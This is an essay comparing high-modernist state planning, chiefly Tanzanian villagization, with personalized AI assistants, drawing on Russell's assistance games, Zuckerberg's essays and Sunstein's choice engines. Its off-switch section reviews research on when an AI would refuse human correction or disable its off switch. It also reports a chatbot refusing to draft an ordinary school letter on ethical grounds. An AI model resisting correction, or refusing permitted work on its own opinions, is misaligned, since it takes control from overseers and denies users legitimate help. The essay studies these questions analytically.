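# Whether personalized, well-meaning AI avoids the failures of high-modernist planning

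## High-modernist planning and the promise of personalized AI

High modernism is the political scientist James C. Scott's name for the confident belief that experts can redesign a society by scientific plan, with little regard for how people there already live and work. Governments acted on this belief through much of the twentieth century. They collectivized farms, built new capital cities and moved millions of villagers, often sincerely believing that the villagers would be better off. Some of these schemes ended in disaster.

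Some people argue that an AI system could help people live better without repeating the planners' errors, provided it learns about each person individually and corrects itself as it goes. Others argue that such a system would press one idea of the good life more thoroughly than any ministry could, because people notice orders more readily than persuasion or changes in their surroundings. The disagreement depends a good deal on what went wrong in the planned schemes, and Scott's account is the usual starting point.

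### Legibility and practical knowledge

Scott (1998) begins *Seeing Like a State* by observing that governments cannot tax, conscript or help people they cannot find, and that premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' land, wealth or even identity. Later governments addressed this by requiring permanent surnames, standardizing weights and measures, and drawing up cadastral maps, which record who owns each plot of land. Scott uses the term "legibility" for this simplification of people and places into categories that an administrator can read and act on.

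Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) contrasts local naming, which suits people who already know the place, with official naming, which lets a stranger identify anyone, in many places, by one standard method. A Welshman who called himself John, son of Thomas, son of William, gave his neighbors all they needed to identify him. A court official who had never met Thomas or William learned almost nothing from that name and wanted a fixed surname instead.

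Scott does not treat legibility as bad in itself, since public health and poor relief depend on it. He objects that the simplified picture covers only what interests the official, and that an official with enough power can force the place to match the picture.

A planner's picture of a place often leaves out the knowledge that made the place work. Scott calls this knowledge metis, a Greek word for practical knowledge that people acquire only by doing a thing repeatedly under varying conditions. In one of his examples, a story about early New England, Native Americans advised settlers to plant maize once the oak leaves had grown to the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac gives a calendar date instead, and a date that suits the Connecticut coast is wrong for a Vermont hillside. Another example is the harbor pilot. The captain of a large ship hands over control on approaching port because the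 pilot knows that harbor's currents and sandbars, though much of that knowledge would be useless in the next harbor.

He argues that formal schemes depend on such knowledge and cannot produce it themselves. In a work-to-rule strike, workers follow every regulation to the letter and production nearly stops, because the regulations leave out the improvisations that keep the factory running. A planner who suppresses informal practice therefore also damages the plan.

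British officials in colonial Malawi, for example, told farmers in the lower Shire Valley to build earth ridges against soil erosion. The farmers resisted, and later research supported them. On sandy soil, the ridges caused larger gullies when it rained, then dried out and attracted white ants to the crops' roots. The officials had planned as if the valley were uniform and its farmers all alike, but families differed in their land, labor and needs.

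### The four conditions

Ignorance of this sort explains why a plan fails. It does not explain why a failing plan goes on to wreck the lives of millions, and for that Scott has a separate argument. The worst disasters of state planning, he says, needed four things at once:

1. Administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning the simplifications described above. This gives officials the capacity for large-scale intervention.
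2. High-modernist ideology, which gives them the desire for it.
3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry the design through.
4. A civil society too weak to resist. Civil society here means the organized life of citizens outside the state, which war, revolution or economic collapse can leave prostrate.

The first condition is ordinary in any modern government. Scott thinks even the second can do some good. Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens in a parliamentary system, their ambitions could spur reform. So the same plan might produce a useful program in one country and a catastrophe in another, depending on whether anyone could stop it.

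Scott's evidence is historical, and he picked the cases. In a review, the political scientist David Laitin objected that the selection was eclectic and that Scott made little effort to weigh evidence against his thesis. A single case cannot resolve that objection, but it does show which parts of the argument the facts support.

### Villagization in Tanzania

Scott chose Tanzania partly because the government there meant well. By Scott's figures, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the land at independence, most of them subsistence farmers or herders. In 1962 the president, Julius Nyerere, told parliament that people would have to live in villages if they wanted schools, hospitals, clean water and tractors. In 1967 he added a socialist aim, which was for villagers to farm together in cooperatives named after *ujamaa*, or "familyhood", so that the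 country would not divide into rich farmers and hired laborers. He wanted people to join voluntarily and wrote that "Socialist communities cannot be established by compulsion."

Some people did form communal villages voluntarily. In the remote Songea district, young activists of the ruling party began founding them in 1960, and fifteen of the villages eventually formed an association. Nyerere held one up as a model. Then officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, which the villagers thought was hard work for no profit, and the association protested. In 1968 the party banned the association and took its assets, although the villagers had independently done more or less what the policy was meant to achieve.

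Elsewhere, progress disappointed the government, and it began to pressure people rather than persuade them. When Nyerere decided in 1970 that everyone in the drought-prone Dodoma region should move within fourteen months, officials made it known that only people in ujamaa villages would get famine relief. In December 1973 he announced by radio that the whole rural population must live in villages by the end of 1976. Lal's *Self-Reliance and the State* (2014) also dates the compulsory drive to 1973, while African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) dates it to 1972. The Dodoma episode suggests that the change was gradual and that coercion began before the formal order.

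Estimates of the number of people who moved differ by a factor of two or more. Scott says at least 5 million. *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew 2008) gives about 10 million for 1967 to 1977, which includes the voluntary phase. Nyerere reported about 9.1 million villagers in June 1975 and later about 13 million in 7,684 villages. Scott distrusts the official totals because many villages existed only on paper and others predated the campaign.

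The campaign's first failure was its choice of land. Officials liked sites along the main roads, where they could reach and inspect them. Roughly 60 percent of the new villages were on semiarid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk long distances to usable plots and could no longer watch their crops for pests. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. Agricultural officers wanted one crop per field, in straight rows. But farmers in the coffee districts had long planted bananas and beans among the coffee, and evidence was accumulating that some mixed planting was productive and ecologically sound. When families refused to leave, police and officials pulled down or burned their houses.

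Little news of the trouble reached national leaders. At village meetings, officials mostly lectured and gave instructions. A member of parliament in the Dodoma region lost the right to stand for re-election after siding with a village in a land dispute. Officials' careers depended on how many people they moved and how many villages they founded, so they counted a few truckloads of angry families beside a row of surveyor's pegs as a village. Some officials had a house dismantled to move it fifty feet into line. Nyerere saw the campaign largely through their statistics. When he learned of the brutality, he was dismayed but called such cases untypical, and the campaign continued.

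It is hard to say how much this damaged the food supply. Tanzania imported huge amounts of food from 1973 through 1975, and Scott attributes much of that to the campaign. But a drought halved the harvest in 1974, after two poor years, and Scott concedes that he cannot separate the two causes. The imports also began in 1973, and the general order did not come until December of that year. The choice of sites is better evidence for his thesis than the imports are, since drought does not explain why the villages were placed beside the road.

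Later research does not overturn the verdict of failure for agriculture, but it finds some benefits elsewhere. In *Tanzania*, Gerlach reports exhausted soils, stagnant yields and old elites taking over the village administrations, but also many new small businesses. In *Engendering Villagization*, women in the Lindi region, looking back many years later, described lasting benefits from resettlement. In *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022) compared people by age and by how strongly the policy had affected their area. Those with more exposure identified more with the nation, saw the state as more legitimate and married across ethnic lines more often, but they also demanded less democratic accountability. The researchers think that what children learned in the village schools explains most of this. If they are right, later approval of the policy is hard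 to use as evidence of its success, because the policy helped shape the people judging it.

Scott does not think that a kinder or slower campaign would have succeeded. Even with more time and skill, he writes, the party-state "could not possibly have assembled and digested the information" that its plan required. In his review of the book, the political scientist Russell Hardin blamed the failure of collectivization on bad incentives rather than neglect of local knowledge. If Hardin is right, a planner with perfect knowledge of every farm could still have failed, because the farmers would have had little reason to work the collective fields.

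### What personalized beneficent AI would be

Scott's remark about information helps explain the hopes for AI. A ministry in the 1970s could not learn the circumstances of several million households, but a computer system that converses with each of them perhaps could. Here, "personalized beneficent AI" means a system that aims at a person's good and has three further features.

A personalized AI system would model each user separately and in detail. Scott observes that the great planners instead designed for an abstract citizen who needed a certain number of square feet of housing and liters of water, and who had no tastes, history or opinions.

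If a suggestion turns out badly or the person rejects it, a personalized AI system updates its model and does something different next time. Nyerere's officials, by contrast, had to meet a deadline and report a number.

And it applies no uniform rule. Nothing in it corresponds to the standard village plan or the compulsory acre of tobacco.

Suppose two people ask such a system to help them save money. One is a nurse with a steady salary who spends too much when she is tired. The other is a taxi driver with an uneven income who sends his mother cash whenever she asks. The system might suggest that the nurse set up an automatic monthly transfer into savings, and that the driver build a small reserve in good weeks. If he says his mother's needs come first, it drops any advice to send her less. A single savings rule for the whole population would not treat them so differently.

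It is unsettled whether a machine can acquire the knowledge Scott called metis. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who with Marion Fourcade has described machine classification as "high-tech modernism", takes up the question in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, simplifies the text it learns from, but it is not a rule or a set of rules. Farrell concludes that such models are neither metis nor the formal, rule-like knowledge Scott contrasted with it. He leaves open whether they will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

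Parts of the definition already fit products in everyday use. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it extended the feature to draw on a user's past conversations. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The figure includes people who used ChatGPT without memory, and an assistant can remember a user without aiming at the user's good. Still, a company can now record what each of a very large number of people has said they want, and shape its answers accordingly.

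Three ordinary ideas are needed to describe what a system like this does to a person.

Paternalism means steering or overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. A woman who hides her father's cigarettes is being paternalistic if she does it because he has a weak heart, but not if she does it because she hates the smell.

Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, defaults and wording within which a person chooses. For example, an employer can enroll new staff in a pension unless they opt out, or enroll them only if they opt in. Staff have the same options either way, but those who never fill in a form get a pension only in the first case. A nudge is a change to the choice architecture that steers people without removing any option. An AI assistant that suggests three restaurants for dinner also arranges a choice, by selecting the restaurants and the order in which they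 appear.

Means are the ways a system acts on a person, and ends are the outcomes it is built to bring about. A navigation app may send every driver by a different route and change the route as traffic builds up, so its means are individual. If the designers have set it to minimize travel time, all those routes serve a single end, and a driver who would rather see the coast has to keep overriding it. The distinction is harder to see in the savings example, because the nurse and the driver received different advice but had both asked to save money. A system that aims at a person's good in general needs a conception of flourishing, a view of what makes a human life go well, and the three features do not determine whose view it uses.

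Scott's planners had their own view of how people should live, the administrative tools to plan for it, and the police to enforce it, and the people they moved had little chance to organize against them. How many of these four conditions does personalization remove?

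## The case that an AI can serve each person's own preferences

On the most optimistic view, personalization removes the planner's confidence that he knows how other people should live, which is where the failures of high-modernist planning begin. An AI whose only task is to learn what each person wants and help them get it would have no plan of its own to impose on anyone. If a family refused to move, that would be a reason to leave them where they are.

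This view also addresses Scott's point about information, because a machine that started without a plan would have to learn about people's circumstances before it could do anything useful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this idea in detail.

### Russell's three principles

Russell thinks AI researchers have been building machines the wrong way. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. This works in chess, but he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside such settings people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he gave the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport, then hears that her child is in the emergency room. If reaching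 the airport is the car's fixed objective, nothing in its design makes it turn around.

Russell proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

He uses both "preferences" and "behavior" broadly. Preferences cover everything from pizza toppings to the kind of life a person would choose. Behavior includes requests, silences and everything people have ever written down.

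Critics asked Russell whose values he planned to install in machines. He answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that the magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell says that installing values is exactly the mistake to avoid, because people are so likely to get them wrong. He wants machines to predict "for each person, which life that person would prefer", while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, a machine could learn billions of preference models, one for each person on Earth. He adds that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

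The Facebook comparison shows that a company can store that many models, but not that the models are accurate or that the company uses them to benefit the people they describe. Today's chatbots also fall short of the proposal. Developers commonly adjust them using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes these methods for treating preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. Remembering an individual user makes a chatbot somewhat more personal, but developers still trained the underlying system on pooled judgments.

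### How an assistance game works

Russell and his collaborators turned the three principles into a mathematical model, which they now call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under that earlier name. The game has two players, a person and a machine. Both try to maximize the same score, which measures how well things go by the person's own preferences.

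When the players take turns, a round goes like this:

1. The person knows her preferences, which the model represents by a quantity θ. The machine does not know θ. It starts with a probability for each value that θ might have.
2. The person does something, and the machine observes it.
3. The machine updates its probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each possible θ by how likely a person with those preferences would be to act that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
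4. The machine takes the action that it expects to score best, given the new probabilities.

The machine tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee every morning, it tries to get coffee for her without starting to want coffee itself.

Because both players share the score, the person has a reason to teach the machine her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a machine that started with no information about her tastes would conclude from this that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total score of 46.92. If she makes one of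 each, the machine infers that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own two items are worth 0.02 less to her this way, but the machine's are worth 4.1 more.

In an assistance game, the machine has no reason to suppress a protest, since the protest gives it information that helps raise its only score. In Songea, by contrast, the party banned the villagers' association after the association protested against the tobacco order.

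Teaching does require the person to know roughly what the machine believes about her. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which analyzes the same model, her best move depends on the machine's current belief, and both players know the probabilities it started with. Someone using a commercial assistant usually knows neither its current belief nor its starting probabilities.

### What a veto is worth

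The model also gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a machine that can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the nurse who wants to save money has an assistant that is considering moving part of her salary into an account that locks it away for a year. The transfer is worth +10 to her if she can spare the money and −20 if she needs it for rent. The assistant puts the probability that she can spare it at 0.6, while she knows whether she can. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.

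| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the transfer regardless | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and lets her veto it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is the best option because she stops the transfer in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person is rational, proposing the action is never worse than either alternative, and it is better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action would help or harm. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) and the expected loss from the bad ones (here 8). If the machine is certain how the action will turn out, one of those amounts is zero and asking gains nothing.

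The most important assumption is that the veto reflects the person's real interest. Suppose the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever case she is in. The value of asking falls to 6 − 14*e*, so if she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time, the assistant does better to leave her money alone.

That leaves plenty of room for her mistakes, but only because the assistant was so unsure. If it is instead 95 percent confident that she can spare the money, making the transfer without asking is worth 8.5, and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The assistant should then transfer the money without asking if she errs more than about one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

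The model still allows paternalism. A machine built this way overrides people when it has high enough confidence in its estimate of what is good for them and low enough confidence in their judgment. Most people would want it to do that with a toddler, but the officials who lectured Tanzanian villagers at meetings seem to have thought of the villagers in much the same way as toddlers.

The person also has to know enough to use the veto well. If the nurse has no idea whether she can spare the money, her best option is to refuse every time, so asking her is worth 0. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Russell and his co-authors, shows that a machine may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. An assistant that has read all the nurse's bank statements could easily have such information.

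Another assumption is that the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. A personal assistant has many other sources, since it needs detailed knowledge of the user to tailor its help to her.

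Later work has narrowed the result further. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because, even if it does, it is not certain of learning what people actually prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though this uncertainty is not enough by itself.

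Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, because it cannot determine which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, which would be very large for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life.

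### Zuckerberg's personal agents

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made a political case for personal AI in two essays about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. In the first, *Personal Superintelligence* (July 30, 2025), he says that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their own goals and become the person they aspire to be. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to direct AI centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving people to live on a dole.

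The second essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* of August 10, 2026, is closer to Scott's subject. Zuckerberg writes that hoping for an enlightened absolute power to provide for humanity has not gone well historically. People define the best life differently, he argues, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence." Instead, he proposes that everyone have a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, finances, relationships and hobbies.

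AI developers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system act as people intend or in line with human values. Zuckerberg defines it as making an agent share the user's goals and values rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that a rival's model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. The refusal is a fair example of a developer's opinion reaching users who didn't ask for it.

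Russell relies on each machine being uncertain about what its user wants. Zuckerberg relies more on many people's agents checking one another, with no single system in charge. He also argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This argument is weak because social media feeds also have billions of users, and Russell cites them as systems that optimize for clicks at the users' expense.

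Zuckerberg describes an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Sherry Turkle, the founding director of MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected to bringing an AI into his most intimate family moments. "What is the AI doing that a loving father couldn't do", she asked, or wouldn't want to do? *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports her worry that such agents will take over things that other people savor. A defender could reply that Zuckerberg asked for the recipes and still does the baking. But Turkle's criticism applies even if the agent reads his preferences perfectly, because planning something for a child may be part of what makes the afternoon worth having, and an agent can take that away while giving him the result he asked for.

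PPC Land, a trade publication that covers digital advertising, found that the word "advertising" never appears in the 2026 essay, although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission matters because in an assistance game the machine's score is exactly the person's score. An agent that also earned money by steering its user toward certain purchases would have a second score, and the results about deference would no longer apply to it. Zuckerberg promises free versions, an auction for people who want to pay for more computing power, and a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. The private mode limits what the company can learn but doesn't determine what the agent recommends.

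None of this proves that Meta's agents would serve advertisers. Much of the other criticism concerned Zuckerberg himself. According to The Week's *Meta*, a roundup of press reactions, Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocked the head of a $1.5 trillion company for posing as a critic of corporate power, while Adam Thierer of National Review welcomed an optimistic voice. Even if Zuckerberg's motives are self-serving, he could still be right that one system cannot suit everyone.

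### When people want incompatible things

Modeling each person separately does not tell an AI what to do when two people want incompatible things. In a reply that Gardels also published, Russell imagines an AI that adds up everyone's utility, meaning how strongly each person wants an outcome, and picks the action with the highest total. If an action affects only people in China, or only Americans, that group's preferences decide it. If it affects both groups and they disagree, Russell says, whoever decides has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI, the United Nations or God.

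That is correct, but a machine that knows each person's preferences can still override some of them. Suppose it is choosing the site for a reservoir. Ninety families would each gain 1 from it, and ten families who live on the site would each lose 8. The total is +10, so the machine builds the reservoir. The ten families have to move, even if the machine knows exactly what their homes mean to them, which Nyerere's officials did not.

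The answer also depends on measuring different people's feelings on a common scale. If each of the ten families really loses 9.5, the total is −5 and they stay. Russell lists comparing people's feelings as an open problem, along with how to handle malicious preferences and people who mainly want to have more than their neighbors.

Zuckerberg avoids having to add up people's preferences by leaving conflicts to competition. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. PPC Land points out that he skips the case where nearly everyone has an agent but some agents are much better than others. His auction for computing power could produce that inequality. Even equally good lawyers need a court and a body of law, so competition between agents depends on common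 rules that no individual's preferences can supply.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, instead of targeting preferences at all. The people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant might help its user write a stern letter to a neighbor but refuse to help her cheat him. This brings back shared rules, but people would have agreed to them. Scott thought planners could do some good under a similar condition, when they had to bargain with organized citizens.

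The claim that personalized AI avoids the planner's error is therefore strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them, such as how to save or what to eat.

### Whether behavior shows what people want

Even an AI that serves each person's own preferences has to work out what the person wants, and behavior can be poor evidence of that. For example, a woman who has spent years trying to quit smoking might still buy cigarettes nine days out of ten.

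Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the usual formula makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β × U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. With β set to 1, if a smoker buys cigarettes on nine days out of ten, the formula implies that they are worth about 2.2 units more to her than going without. Because the formula treats mistakes as random, it cannot represent buying cigarettes as a mistake that she makes nearly every day, and more days of the same behavior only strengthen the inference that she wants to smoke.

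One could have the machine learn her weaknesses together with her preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot separate the two. They split a person into a set of preferences and a "planner", which is whatever turns those preferences into actions. Several such pairs fit the smoker equally well:

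- She wants to smoke and acts on it.
- She wants to quit and lacks the willpower.
- She wants the reverse of whatever she seems to want, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict everything she will do. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd explanations are simpler. To choose among these explanations, the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from observation alone.

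Russell replied to this on the podcast with the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing winning moves. But someone who wanted to lose would at least resign when he had an easy checkmate. Russell says it makes no sense to call something a person's goal if they never take even the most obvious route to it. He therefore assumes "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can start with these obvious choices and then interpret harder ones. For example, the Go player Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo because he could not calculate better ones, and nobody should conclude that he wanted to lose.

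This rules out the reversed explanation, and people do work out one another's wishes every day. But minimal rationality is an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs, and Russell described his disagreement with Armstrong as perhaps a matter of emphasis. The assumption also helps least in the cases that matter most, such as smoking. Buying cigarettes at the shop counter is an easy choice, and the smoker makes it the same way nearly every day, so under minimal rationality that would be evidence that she wants to smoke.

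The machine could ask her what she wants. Russell's third principle allows this because speech is a form of behavior, and her answer would rule out many possibilities. But people do not always know what they want. Russell says he has no idea whether he would love or hate durian, a fruit that divides people sharply, because he has never tried it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as they think a choice through. If so, she may not have a finished answer to give, and the machine's questions may affect the one she reaches.

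If the smoker does say that she wants to quit, her words conflict with her purchases, and the machine needs a rule for which to follow. It will keep supplying her with cigarettes if the rule favors her purchases, or treat those purchases as mistakes to correct if the rule favors her words.

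## The case for AI that corrects mistakes and leaves people free to refuse

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues that in cases like the smoker's, an AI may treat a person's choice as a mistake and advise her against it, but should usually leave her free to make it anyway. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler set out a similar approach for governments in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Sunstein applies it to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), *Brave new world?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026).

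In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Sunstein starts from an argument for leaving people alone. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that outsiders interfere on the basis of "general presumptions" and often misapply them to individual cases. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for liberty on how little anyone knows of what other people know. Both arguments resemble Scott's complaint about planners. Sunstein thinks they are still largely right, but that research on human error has weakened them by showing that people also misjudge what will be good for them. An AI that knows a person's circumstances could rely less on general presumptions and might also notice errors she would miss.

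### Buying a car with a choice engine

Sunstein calls such a system a "choice engine." People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. It may be a simple algorithm or a large language model.

He wants choice engines to reduce what economists call internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. (Externalities are costs that they impose on others.) A common cause of internalities is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits and too little to later ones.

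*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives US Environmental Protection Agency estimates for two sedans, one that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. At 15,000 miles a year, the less efficient car uses $400 more fuel annually. Suppose the efficient car costs $2,000 more and a woman choosing between them would keep it for eight years. If she discounts future savings at 4 percent a year, they are worth about $2,690 today, so buying the efficient car leaves her about $690 better off.

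Many buyers may undervalue those savings. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would value the savings at $430 to $1,050 and choose the cheaper car, and the $690 she loses by doing so is an internality.

With a choice engine, the purchase might go like this:

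1. She says how far she drives, how long she expects to keep the car and what she cares about, such as size or safety.
2. The engine adds each car's running costs to its price. If she drives only 7,500 miles a year, her fuel savings are worth about $1,350, and on cost alone the cheaper car really is better for her.
3. It ranks a few cars as Good, Better and Best, with an explanation, or picks out one as "Best For You". This may be a car that she would never have seriously considered.
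4. It may also count the harm that each car's emissions do to other people, for example at $100 per ton of carbon. It could do this by default or only when she asks, and it could show her the ranking both ways.
5. She takes the advice, asks to see other cars or ignores it.

Personalization helps most in step 2. The government's fuel label shows every buyer the same cost estimates, and the light driver would lose money by relying on them.

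Engines can also be more paternalistic. In Sunstein's retirement-plan example, a moderately paternalistic engine displays the question "are you sure you want to?" or requires extra clicks before someone can choose a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic engine would block the choice.

Sunstein tried the idea in 2024 by asking ChatGPT for a mid-size car with good fuel economy. It listed seven, and he thought the answer was pretty good. But he had asked for fuel economy, so ChatGPT had no present bias to correct. A harder test would use a buyer who doesn't mention fuel economy and would later regret leaving it out.

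### Uneven effects of labels and reports

Sunstein bases his argument for tailoring on evidence that uniform measures often affect people who don't need help more than those who do. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. If the people who need help eat as before and feel ashamed, the labels may do more harm than good, even if the average diner orders a healthier meal.

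Allcott and colleagues explain why the average can mislead. In the simplest case of their model, with no taxes and a competitive market, the harm from misjudging a product's value grows with the square of the error, because doubling the error causes about twice as many bad purchases and about doubles the average harm from each.

Imagine an inattentive shopper who overvalues a pack of soda by $2 because she ignores its effect on her health, and a careful shopper who values it correctly:

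| Situation | Inattentive shopper's error | Careful shopper's error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +$2 | $0 | +$1 | 2 |
| Label affects only the careful shopper | +$2 | −$1 | +$0.50 | 2.5 |
| Label affects only the inattentive shopper | +$1 | $0 | +$0.50 | 0.5 |

Both labels reduce the average error by the same amount, but one makes things worse by scaring a shopper who was making no mistake, while the other removes three quarters of the harm.

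Allcott and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2021 online experiment with 2,619 people. Participants first answered 28 questions about nutrition and said whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Three days later, they chose between their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free substitutes at various prices. They then made similar choices again, but this time each person saw either no label, enlarged nutrition facts, a stop-sign health warning or a graphic warning. The researchers shipped drinks to about 22 percent of participants based on their choices, so people had a reason to choose honestly.

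On average, the labels reduced what people would pay for a 12-pack of a sugary drink, relative to the sugar-free substitute, by $0.43. The effect varied greatly (standard deviation $0.86) and was weaker among people the researchers judged more biased. The graphic warning had about a third as much effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much soda as on everyone else.

The average participant also said they would pay about $2 to have the nutrition facts on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. Leaving out these feelings about the labels themselves, the researchers estimate that the labels raised total welfare slightly if the drinks were untaxed and lowered it if the government already taxed them at the best rate. They made strong assumptions to measure bias and doubt that their exact figures apply elsewhere, but they expect large differences between people in other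 settings too.

Home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with other households', give Sunstein a better example of what targeting could add. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, sent households some reports and then used a list of prices to measure how much they would pay to keep receiving them. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* puts the sample at 19,929 households. On average, people would pay something for the reports, but some would pay to stop them. The program raised welfare overall, but Allcott and Kessler estimate that the usual methods might overstate the gains from such reports by $620 million because they ignore the burden on recipients. They also estimate that using an algorithm to choose which households receive reports would double the gains.

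That algorithm decides who gets a standard report. Choice engines are supposed to tailor the advice itself, and the evidence for tailoring advice is weaker. In a separate experiment with 1,267 car owners, Allcott and colleagues tested a fuel-cost label calculated from each person's mileage and gas price. They could not distinguish its effect from that of the ordinary labels. The five groups averaged only about 250 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The label also offered only a single personalized number, much less than a choice engine would offer.

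Personalized messages may also work best on people who were already inclined to act. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) reports a field study of electricity and hot-water use that compared two treatments. In the more effective one, the quarter of participants with the largest estimated electricity savings already scored higher than the rest on pro-environmental attitudes (3.77 against 3.51) and had larger living budgets. There is good evidence that a uniform measure can help some people and hurt others, but it is much less clear that an AI would reach the people it misses.

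### Whether anyone can avoid steering

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture Ethical Considerations*, Sunstein argues that a government cannot avoid influencing people's choices, which customs, sellers and even the weather also influence. Some critics would prefer that nobody steer these choices, but since that is impossible, it is pointless to object to nudging in general. People can still reasonably object to particular nudges.

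He is right that a list of cars has to put some car first. But an engine could sort them by price, or let the buyer decide how to sort them. The order would still influence her, but nobody would have to judge what was good for her. Choice architecture may be unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be paternalistic. Tanzanian farmers already lived with customs and weather they had not chosen, but that was no reason for officials to move them. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) concludes that no one can assess a nudge's effect on welfare without considering its context, which the inevitability argument does not do.

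### Safeguards against bad engines

Sunstein's own list of dangers starts with engines that are too crude. An engine that used only a person's age and income might give nearly everyone the same advice, recreating the problem it was meant to solve. Language models also show some human biases, and they may have others that nobody has identified.

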